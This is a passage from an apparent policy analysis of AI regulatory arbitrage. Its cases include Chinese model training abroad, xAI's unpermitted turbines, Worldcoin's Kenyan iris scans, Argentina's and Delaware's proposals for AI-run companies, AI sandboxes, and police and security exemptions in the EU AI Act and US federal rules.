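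Larger companies did the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that such training had increased after the United States tightened its chip controls that April. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had stockpiled American chips before the controls tightened and continued to train in China.

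Chinese developers could not legally buy the best chips for use in China, however much paperwork they filed, so they faced something closer to a ban than an added burden. Moving training abroad also doesn't mean losing customers, and the finished model is easy to copy, so it's unsurprising that training moved quickly. But the move isn't evidence of where the models were used. A chatbot trained in Malaysia and offered in Shanghai is still subject to Chinese rules on chatbots.

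Manus is a start-up built in China that makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and booking travel. In spring 2025, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury then asked about the deal because a new American rule restricted investment in Chinese AI. By July, Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China.

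Manus needed American money and relied on American models, both of which were hard to get from Beijing, so looser AI rules are a poor explanation for its move to Singapore. The company also remained subject to Chinese scrutiny after it left. When Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export and investment rules.

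Both cases make relocation look easier than it would be for most AI deployments. The companies were escaping restrictions on what they could buy, and moving solved that problem. A company escaping restrictions on what it may do to the public would have to stop serving the people those restrictions protect, or hope that the authorities where those people live could not enforce the law.

### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

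Elon Musk's AI company xAI needed electricity for Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the grid could supply it. *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that the company installed 35 gas turbines without air-quality permits near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that already had an oil refinery and a steel mill nearby. After residents protested, xAI sought permits for some of the turbines. It also expanded across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed as many as 27 more without permits. Mississippi's regulators initially classed these as "temporary mobile engines", which exempted them from the standard permitting process.

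Aguilar, a Harvard business student, calls this regulatory arbitrage. The term fits the classification of the turbines as temporary better than it fits the move to Southaven. The first turbines ran without permits in Tennessee too, so xAI did not need to cross the state line to avoid a permit. Southaven had other advantages, including a former power plant that an xAI affiliate had bought and a location close enough to send electricity to Memphis. The exemption for temporary equipment probably mattered more than the difference between the two states.

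Environmental groups say a January 2026 federal rule confirms that the turbines need permits, but Mississippi's regulators disagree. The civil rights group NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center have sued under the Clean Air Act. A Harvard-led study that Aguilar cites projected that 41 permanent turbines would cause up to $44 million a year in health damage.

This is a local pollution problem of the kind Greenstone studied, and it doesn't show that risky uses of AI moved. It does illustrate why delay matters, since the wait gave xAI a reason to avoid the permit process even if it could have afforded the permit.

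Aguilar makes a similar argument about the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies. Workers in Kenya earn $1.50 to $2 an hour on one platform, while Americans may earn $15 or more for identical work. The platform treats the Kenyans as independent contractors, which frees it from minimum-wage and safety rules. But a wage gap this large would attract the work to Kenya even if the two countries had the same labour law, so weak protection is at most part of the explanation.

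### Iris scans in Kenya

World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, photographs people's irises and gives them a digital ID meant to prove that they are human and not an AI. In many countries it has also paid them in its own cryptocurrency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind it. A 2022 investigation by MIT Technology Review found that World had tested the system in 24 countries, 14 of them developing, and that its recruiters had often failed to explain what would happen to people's data.

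Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company in May 2023 to stop collecting such data. The company launched publicly that July anyway, and thousands of people queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50. The government suspended the scans in August. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected the data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data within seven days.

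This could be sorting, in which a company tries a risky technology first on people with little protection. Poverty also explains much of the pattern, because an offer of $50 attracts more people in Nairobi than in Zurich. But World also recruited in rich countries with strict privacy laws, including Germany and Spain. Spain's regulator ordered a halt in March 2024, seven months after Kenya's government acted. World began offering its tokens in the United States only in 2025, after the government became friendlier to cryptocurrency. American financial rules therefore seem to have affected where World operated more than any country's rules on biometric data did.

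Kenya had passed its data protection law in 2019, but the commissioner's order did not stop the scans, and the court did not rule until almost two years after the launch. Deleting the data cannot undo any use the company had already made of it.

### A start-up that moved to stricter rules

Langdock, founded in Berlin in 2023, gives companies a controlled way to use AI models made by others. In March 2025 its chief executive said a move to the United States was "still on the table" because the country was more dynamic in AI, according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). Eighteen months later, the company instead moved its legal headquarters out of the United States.

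The lawyer Martin Steiger reported in June 2026 that an American parent owned all of Langdock's German operating company. In September, a new German holding company took over the shares, according to Steiger's *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (2026). Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) reports that Langdock spent millions on the change and calls it "highly unusual".

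Langdock moved to attract customers. Its chief executive had told Tech.eu that European firms had more concerns about regulation and data than American ones. An American parent was awkward for a company trying to reassure them, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. *German public sector keen to end reliance on US tech* (Deuse, 2026) reports that this law worries German data protection advocates. The move also followed criticism of Langdock's American ownership, according to Steiger and Von Gunten in the data protection podcast *DAT431 KI-Dienst Langdock*.

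Very little of Langdock's service moved. The same German company runs it, mostly on infrastructure from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, although LKZ's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) says Langdock plans to invest in its own data centre. Steiger says it's still unclear who controls the new parent company. Steiger thinks most customers won't mind, because they want to use American AI and feel that they're complying with regulations.

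Codesphere, a German cloud software company, has made the same change. Its clients include public bodies, according to YPOG, the law firm that advised it. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a strict jurisdiction can attract a company whose customers care which country's laws apply to it. In the inequality for AI deployers, such a company would lose sales by leaving that jurisdiction and could gain sales by moving there.

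Where companies choose to incorporate is a poor measure of whether they are fleeing AI rules. Since mid-2024, Tesla, Coinbase, Dropbox and several other well-known companies have moved their incorporation to a different American state, and most of those that moved chose Nevada or Texas, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business from Delaware to Nevada and complained of growing uncertainty in Delaware's courts, which handle disputes between shareholders and managers. A hiring tool used in California is subject to California's employment law wherever its maker is incorporated.

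### Threats to leave

In May 2023, Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a lighter law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

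The Californian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the governor vetoed the stricter bill and nobody found out whether companies would have left. After the veto they had no reason to leave over the bill, whether or not the warnings were real. Europe is a better test because it passed its law, but lawmakers softened some of the rules for general-purpose models after lobbying, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

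Companies can therefore benefit from differences between jurisdictions without moving. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in the United States and China influence regulators by using these differences and local governments' wish to protect their own industries. If Wu is right, a count of relocations will underestimate how much the possibility of relocation affects the law.

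### Privacy law and investment

The EU's GDPR has applied since May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In the 2018 working paper, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

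Like Greenstone's comparison of counties, this one counts a deal twice if it moved from one side to the other. The 2018 paper also covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law. It measures where funded companies were based, which is weak evidence of where people used their products.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measures company behavior more directly. It uses records from a large cloud computing provider and finds that EU firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent, and their data processing by 15 percent, relative to similar American firms. These firms could respond to the GDPR by keeping less data, without leaving Europe.

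Other products disappeared rather than moving. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit and that the arrival of new apps then fell by half. The estimates don't show how many of the lost apps were harmful or useful.

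All three studies suggest that a broad digital rule can greatly affect investment and products, but none shows companies moving their riskiest activities to countries with lax rules. The studies are only a rough guide to the effects of AI rules, because the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the AI Act's strictest duties apply to a much narrower set of uses.

### Why famous cases mislead

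Of these companies, only Uber clearly moved an existing risky use of AI to a place with weaker oversight because of a rule. Tesla's robotaxis and World's iris scans may be examples of sorting, though each has another good explanation. The Chinese companies moved training or a headquarters, xAI expanded its electricity supply, and the two German companies moved their parent companies towards stricter rules. Counterexamples include the 20 companies that kept to California's testing rules in 2016, Waymo's 1,700 cars in the state, and the four large American developers that held some products back from Europe without leaving it.

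These cases can't provide a useful rate of relocation because they are not a random sample. Reporters write about companies that leave but seldom about those that comply and stay. Suppose 1,000 companies face a new rule and 10 leave. If newspapers cover all 10 departures and 10 of the 990 companies that stay, half the companies in the news will have left, although only 1 percent of all the companies did.

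News coverage can also miss moves. Uber was famous, its cars were easy to photograph, and the governor of Arizona publicised their arrival. A five-person company that tests a diagnostic tool in a country without a medical-device regulator might attract no attention, especially if it never applied for approval at home. When compliance costs are fixed, small firms have more reason to move than large ones, so the companies reporters know best are probably the least likely to move.

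A better count would start with every company that a rule was about to cover, such as all holders of a testing permit, and follow them for several years. It would add new companies as they appeared, and record where each company's system was used as well as where the company was registered. California's permit records would allow this for self-driving cars. Most other AI products have no such register, although the AI Act will require providers to enter many high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market.

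## Governments that compete by offering lighter rules

Arizona's governor publicly welcomed Uber's test cars in 2016, so the company had a willing host. A government that offers light rules may hope for fees, taxes, jobs or a name for being friendly to new technology. Whether its own residents gain from the bargain depends mostly on where the harm falls. If a government counts only what happens inside its borders, light rules pay when

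gain at home from the activity they attract > s × H

Here H is the total harm the activity causes and s is the share of it that falls at home.

Suppose the activity brings a country $10 million a year and causes $50 million of harm, and s is the share of that harm that falls inside the country. A fleet of badly tested robotaxis does nearly all its harm on local roads. With s at 0.9, the country suffers $45 million of harm to gain $10 million. For an online service with customers all over the world, s might be 0.02, and the country suffers only $1 million of harm for the same gain. The total harm is five times the gain in both cases, but only the first government has a selfish reason to refuse.

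This suggests that AI havens will mostly be small places that host services used elsewhere. It also helps explain why Arizona stopped welcoming Uber's self-driving cars soon after one killed a pedestrian there.

### Ships and their legal homes

Shipping has the oldest market in which businesses can choose a convenient legal home. Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for its safety standards and its crew's working conditions. Some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee, and the ships never have to visit. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity on their registers, and an American company runs Liberia's register from an office in Virginia.

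In November 2002 the tanker Prestige, registered in the Bahamas, broke up off north-western Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The Bahamas' own beaches were not at risk, however well it had supervised the ship.

An AI company's place of incorporation is its nearest equivalent to a ship's flag. It usually matters less, because rules such as the EU AI Act apply to whoever sells in the market. But company law depends on where a company is incorporated. American courts, for example, generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide whether its owners must pay debts that the company can't. In 2026 Argentina and the US state of Delaware both proposed company laws designed for businesses run by AI.

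### Argentina's offer

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. Six days later, Milei and the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, advertised the plan to the world's technology firms in the Financial Times. They promised to keep AI "unregulated" and to create a "non-human corporation", operated entirely by AI agents or robots, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). They wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for seventeenth-century trade. The offer also includes a low corporate tax rate, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

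The bill is about company law, not AI safety. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes two relevant legal forms. A company could do business through AI agents without employees, provided it put "Automated" in its name. Founders could also set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs according to code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Public registries could not add their own restrictions.

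The draft requires more human involvement than the advertisement suggested. Even the DAO, its most autonomous form, needs a human legal representative to sign for it and, wherever money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. It also needs a promoter, the person who signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for obligations the company takes on during setup.

That last protection is limited, because the promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. If the promoter rents an office before registration, the landlord can pursue the promoter for the rent. If an AI agent cheats customers two years later, the customers must claim against the company's assets or show that its administrators broke the law or abused their powers.

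The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a company without a clearly accountable human leaves the gap in liability that company law is supposed to close, since nobody can send an AI to prison. Milei had compared the plan to the creation of the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also opposed the plan, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

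Milei answered Harari in a statement published as the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued mainly that a legal entity has assets that a victim can claim, and that victims need those assets even more if AI-run firms are riskier than others. He added that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. Harari had written that an AI would treat bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it. Milei concluded from this that such an AI would probably take fewer risks than a human executive. He blamed the East India Company's abuses on the military and governing powers that the Dutch state had given it.

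Milei is right that a victim is better off with a claim against an AI-run company than with no claim at all, as might happen with anonymous software. But the victim may lose the chance, available with an ordinary company, to sue a human manager who behaved wrongly. The claim is also worth no more than the company's assets. If a company with $100,000 causes $1 million of harm, its victims bear at least $900,000 of it. Even an AI agent that tried above all else to avoid bankruptcy would have no more reason to prevent $100 million of harm than $1 million, because either would bankrupt the company.

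Sturzenegger defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). At a hearing on 11 August, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen called the bill a charter for dishonest dealing that would only free business owners from liability (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*). At the next hearing, provincial officials complained that the bill would take powers that belong to the provinces (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

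The government then retreated when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that a responsible person would have to stand behind every automated company. This would rule out fully automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). But that person could be another company (a "legal person"), so victims might still have to work through several companies to find a human. On 20 August the bill was still in a Senate committee.

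Argentina's experience so far fits the bargain described above. Argentines would be among the first people to deal with these companies, and Argentine lawyers and senators forced the change.

### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware has about a million residents and nearly 2.3 million registered businesses. Taxes and fees from companies with their legal home there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. For now, AICs could exist only inside a 30-month regulatory sandbox.

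An applicant would list every state law, regulation or licence it wanted to be exempt from. A committee chaired by Delaware's secretary of state would normally decide within 30 days. Any agency that administers a listed rule could refuse to waive it, and the committee would have to accept the refusal. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply in full. Each AIC would need enough capital for its business, would have to tell its trading partners that it was a temporary test, and could deal only with other organisations. The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately.

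These are substantial checks, but outsiders would struggle to see how well they worked. The companies' submissions to the state would not be public records, and nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit a company.

The person in charge would also have mixed incentives. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In July, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay argued for the plan in Fortune. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership developing it.

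*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) predicts that AI-run commerce will "migrate offshore" and beyond the reach of any court unless the United States gives it a careful legal home. It doesn't name any business that has done so. At the Argentine hearing in August, the blockchain lawyer Sebastián Heredia Querro warned senators that founders were leaving Argentina because Delaware's laws suited them better. Supporters of the Delaware and Argentine plans thus both warned of losing business to other places.

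AI-run businesses may not need a special law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna has set prices, chosen stock and hired staff since April. Delaware would add a liability shield for owners, who would not have to pay an AIC's debts unless they had left it short of capital or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking.

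Delaware has about 0.3 percent of the American population, so if AICs traded evenly across the country, nearly all the people and businesses they harmed would be in other states. The simple formula therefore implies that Delaware should accept almost anything that pays fees. The draft is stricter than that, probably because companies choose Delaware for its trusted courts, and a scandal could put the existing $2 billion at risk.

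Legal scholars have argued for half a century about whether this kind of concern is enough. In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom" by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, so managers would have reason to choose good law. Winter's argument applies to people who can read the terms and refuse them, as an AIC's trading partners could, since the company would have to warn them. It does not apply to someone whose personal data leaked because an AIC mishandled a client's database.

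Delaware's plan has also attracted opposition. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 19 November, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027.

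### When a supervised trial adds oversight

Defenders of sandboxes say they add oversight, which is true if the activity would otherwise be unsupervised. Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company. If so, an AI-run business that joined Delaware's sandbox would have to meet capital requirements, keep records and answer to a supervisor able to shut it down. But joining is voluntary. A business that disliked those conditions could operate as an ordinary company instead, so the sandbox would tend to miss the least careful operators.

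Utah's scheme relaxes rules that would otherwise stop companies from deploying their AI. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, set up in 2024, agrees with companies which state rules to suspend, for how long and with what safeguards. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes opioid painkillers and medicines for attention deficit disorder. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone.

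This is a case of sorting, because a New York company began a risky use of AI in the state that would allow it. Patients in Utah have less protection than the ordinary rule gave them, though more than if Utah had repealed it. A wrong renewal would harm Utah's own residents, so the state has a strong reason to supervise the trial properly.

That reason is weaker when success in one place makes it easier to enter others. The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox. Companies in a sandbox remain liable for damage they cause, but authorities may not fine them under the Act if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. At the end they receive a report on what they did, which regulators across the EU must take into account favourably when they assess the product. A company therefore has a reason to look for the least demanding sandbox, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory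 Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicted, and a small country could earn a reputation for quick reports on products that it will hardly use. Delaware's draft goes further and would let the committee make agreements under which companies approved elsewhere count as participants in Delaware, and the reverse.

Nobody yet has good data on whether companies shop among AI sandboxes. A useful test would compare applicants' home countries with the sandboxes they chose, then check whether products from the most popular sandboxes caused more problems after release.

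### Is there a race to the bottom?

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules because other governments have weaker ones, and each cut prompts another. Two governments may also loosen their rules in the same year because of lobbying at home or because the rules proved unworkable, so the timing alone doesn't show a race.

Pollution research again gives a useful comparison. The political scientist David Konisky found that American states adjusted how strictly they enforced federal environmental laws in response to the states they competed with. But they followed their competitors towards both stricter and laxer enforcement.

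The EU's delay of its high-risk duties is the most important case in AI. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and border control from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission gave a practical reason for the delay, that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The standards were late, and some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties.

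Competition also contributed to the delay. A 2024 report to the Commission by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules and warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The final text also gives companies more than the time needed to finish the standards. The Commission had proposed that the duties start sooner if the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose a fixed date, so companies will get the full 16 months either way.

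Still, the amendment only postponed the duties, and it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The delay will look more like part of a race to loosen rules if the EU extends it again after the standards are finished.

Some U.S. state officials have openly worried about losing business. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, saying it would harm investment and jobs. Colorado's governor signed a similar law in 2024 despite misgivings about its effect on the technology industry, and legislators later postponed it. Delaware state senator Stephanie Hansen praised the sandbox in a Delaware News announcement for putting the state "ahead of other states".

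But the federal government's attempts to override state AI laws suggest that the states were not already racing to deregulate. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government's main argument for overriding the states was competition with China, which has binding AI rules of its own.

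New York's legislature passed a law on the most capable AI models in 2025, with fines of up to $30 million. Before signing it that December, the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's new law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. New York's law became weaker because of another state's, but the state still has binding rules where it had none before. This case and Britain's delayed AI bill suggest that competition slows and softens new AI rules, but they don't show governments competing to have no rules.

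Companies don't always ask for the lightest rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all called for a single federal standard in place of differing state laws. This is partly a request for lighter rules, because a weak federal law could override stricter state ones, but one standard is also cheaper to follow than many. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law while asking for federal transparency rules.

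Austria has courted AI labs by offering legal stability, though it can't promise them freedom from rules because the AI Act applies there. Argentina would find stability harder to offer because Milei's term ends in December 2027. A company that moved to Buenos Aires because AI was unregulated there would have to guess what the next president will do.

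## Exemptions that remove oversight without any move

Police and border agencies can't move to escape a rule, but they can ask for an exemption, and European police did so while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a Europol document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers. According to the document, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", meaning the position of the member states' governments. One change concerned a duty to publish which AI systems the police use. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but the final Act does exempt police from this duty and contains several other exceptions for police, migration and security agencies.

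Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments moved the deadlines but did not change the wording of these exceptions.

### National security and defence

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole Act, including its bans. The exemption applies whoever uses the system, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service, and a police force when it acts on national security.

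Recital 24 in the EU AI Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains why lawmakers exempted military and national security uses. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states alone, and security work has its own "operational needs". For military uses, including lethal force, the lawmakers considered international law a more suitable framework.

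Rights groups mostly object that the line between national security and ordinary policing is vague. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025) and CDT Europe's *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) both warn about this grey area. Statewatch quotes journalists who fear that police could use AI surveillance on climate protesters by citing national security.

The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. If a police force uses one face recognition system to look for both suspected spies and shoplifters, the Act still covers the search for shoplifters. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a government could not escape EU law just by invoking national security when it made telecoms companies hand data to intelligence agencies. But the court distinguished such orders to companies from measures that a state carries out by itself.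 On that reasoning, an agency that builds and runs its own AI system is harder for EU law to reach than one that makes a company do the work. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, describes Article 2(3) as part of this long dispute between governments and the court, and Statewatch expects more litigation.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 lets countries that join exempt activities that protect their national security interests, and excludes national defence altogether. Civil society groups had urged the negotiators to reject a blanket exemption. Security activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, but this adds little because the countries already had those obligations. They can still exempt these activities from the treaty's own duties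 on documentation, remedies and supervision.

Security agencies are still subject to other laws. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards. The judgment came about eight years after the first complaint, and the complainants knew about the programme only because Edward Snowden had leaked documents describing it.

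### Police, borders and prisons

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in "publicly accessible spaces", with exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours.

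These limits don't apply at passport control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 19*, publicly accessible spaces "should not include prisons or border control", although airports and railway stations are included. The ban therefore covers a police camera in the departure hall but not the same camera above the passport queue. The recital also excludes places that only specific people may enter under security law, which could include a closed migrant camp. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves, and the definition in Article 3 doesn't mention borders, so a court could interpret that definition differently.

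Governments can reasonably say that travellers already have to prove who they are at a border. This is a good argument for comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo, but a weaker one for checking everyone in the queue against a police watchlist.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education, but it later agreed to a narrower ban in negotiations with governments. The final Act lists "polygraphs or similar tools" for migration and border control as high-risk (SpringLex). The list covers such a tool only where another EU or national law permits it, so the Act does not itself authorise border agencies to use one.

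Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. This duty doesn't apply when the law permits the system to be used to detect, prevent or investigate crime. A border guard could probably rely on that exception when looking for smugglers, but probably not when assessing an asylum claim.

Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from a remote face recognition system before anyone acts on it. If a system produces 1,000 false matches and one officer wrongly confirms 5 percent of them, 50 innocent people are at risk of being stopped. If a second officer makes errors at the same rate but independently, both will wrongly confirm only two or three matches. The real benefit would be smaller, because two officers comparing the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes.

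The Act's requirement for a second check doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A second check takes staff and time, which are scarce at a busy crossing. Police and border agencies are also the main users of these systems, so the exception could cover most of the cases where the rule would matter. The Act's other requirements for human supervision still apply.

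Providers of most high-risk systems must enter them in an EU database, and public bodies must register that they use them. For police, migration, asylum and border systems, Article 49(4) puts the entries in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries also contain less information. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that don't apply, and the European Commission's copy of the annex confirms that the entries leave out a system's instructions for use.

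The argument for secrecy is that criminals could learn from disclosure which methods to avoid. Statewatch replies that making these techniques state secrets "simply increases impunity". Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of an investigation than for the fact that an agency has bought a certain kind of software. Secrecy also makes it harder to test the forecast that risky AI will move to where oversight is weakest. Independent researchers won't be able to see the part of the database that could have shown whether risky systems were becoming concentrated at borders.

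Article 46 lets police start using a high-risk system before anyone has certified it when there is an imminent threat to life or an exceptional public security reason. They must request authorisation during or soon after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results, though this can't undo an arrest already made. Statewatch doubts that any existing AI system could deal with such an emergency, and notes that the Act gives no examples.

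Two other limits depend on geography. The Act protects affected people only if they are in the EU. Statewatch points out that someone applying for a visa from abroad therefore has no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision. The agency's duties don't depend on where the applicant is, and data protection law may give the applicant a similar right. Ireland has opted out of some provisions on police cooperation, including the restrictions on live face recognition, although data protection law still applies there.

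Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU, provided they offer "adequate safeguards". Statewatch calls the result "data-laundering". In its example, European police send data to Interpol, Interpol analyses the data with a system that doesn't meet the Act's standards, and the police use the results. The exemption clearly covers Interpol, but it is less clear whether it also exempts a European police force that acts on the results.

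### Deadlines after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets most of the current dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the separate deadline for the EU's large databases.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans, including emotion recognition at work and live face recognition by police | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Since 2 August 2026 |
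| High-risk duties for new police, migration and border systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | By 2 August 2030 |
| Full compliance for AI in large EU databases already running before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The large databases include the Visa Information System and ETIAS, a new system for travellers who don't need a visa. Both will use algorithms to judge whether a person poses a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. The authorities will be able to use these tools on travellers for years before having to meet the Act's high-risk standards. Statewatch describes the deadline as a total exemption until 2030, a slight overstatement because the Act's bans already apply.

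Older commercial systems get more generous terms. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Many AI products change too often to benefit for long. But the rule gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning old systems, much as American air pollution rules encouraged companies to keep old factories running.

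Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A border agency that starts using one in November 2027 has about 32 months longer to comply than one that starts a month later. If such dates influence buyers, purchases should bunch just before December 2027. Public tender records could show this, but the EU database won't.

### Waivers and border searches in the United States

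The White House's Office of Management and Budget issues the main rules on how US federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines a system as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the systems.

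An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after determining in writing that the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary, so the public can learn more about it than about an entry in the EU's secure register. But the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it, whereas a separate authority decides under the EU's urgency rule, though sometimes late. Small pilot projects can also proceed without all the safeguards.

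The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exemption depends on the kind of computer system, so ordinary immigration software isn't exempt just because an official mentions national security. The Biden administration wrote separate rules for national security systems in October 2024, and those rules also allowed waivers.

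All these rules are weaker than statutes. A new administration can rewrite them, as the Trump administration did when it replaced the previous memorandum, and a person harmed by a system can't sue an agency for breaking them.

The border search exception is much older than AI. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution usually requires officials to have a warrant or some grounds for suspicion before they search someone. At the border, courts allow routine searches without either, because a country may control who and what enters it. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, but it has not decided whether that rule applies at the border, and lower courts disagree with one another.

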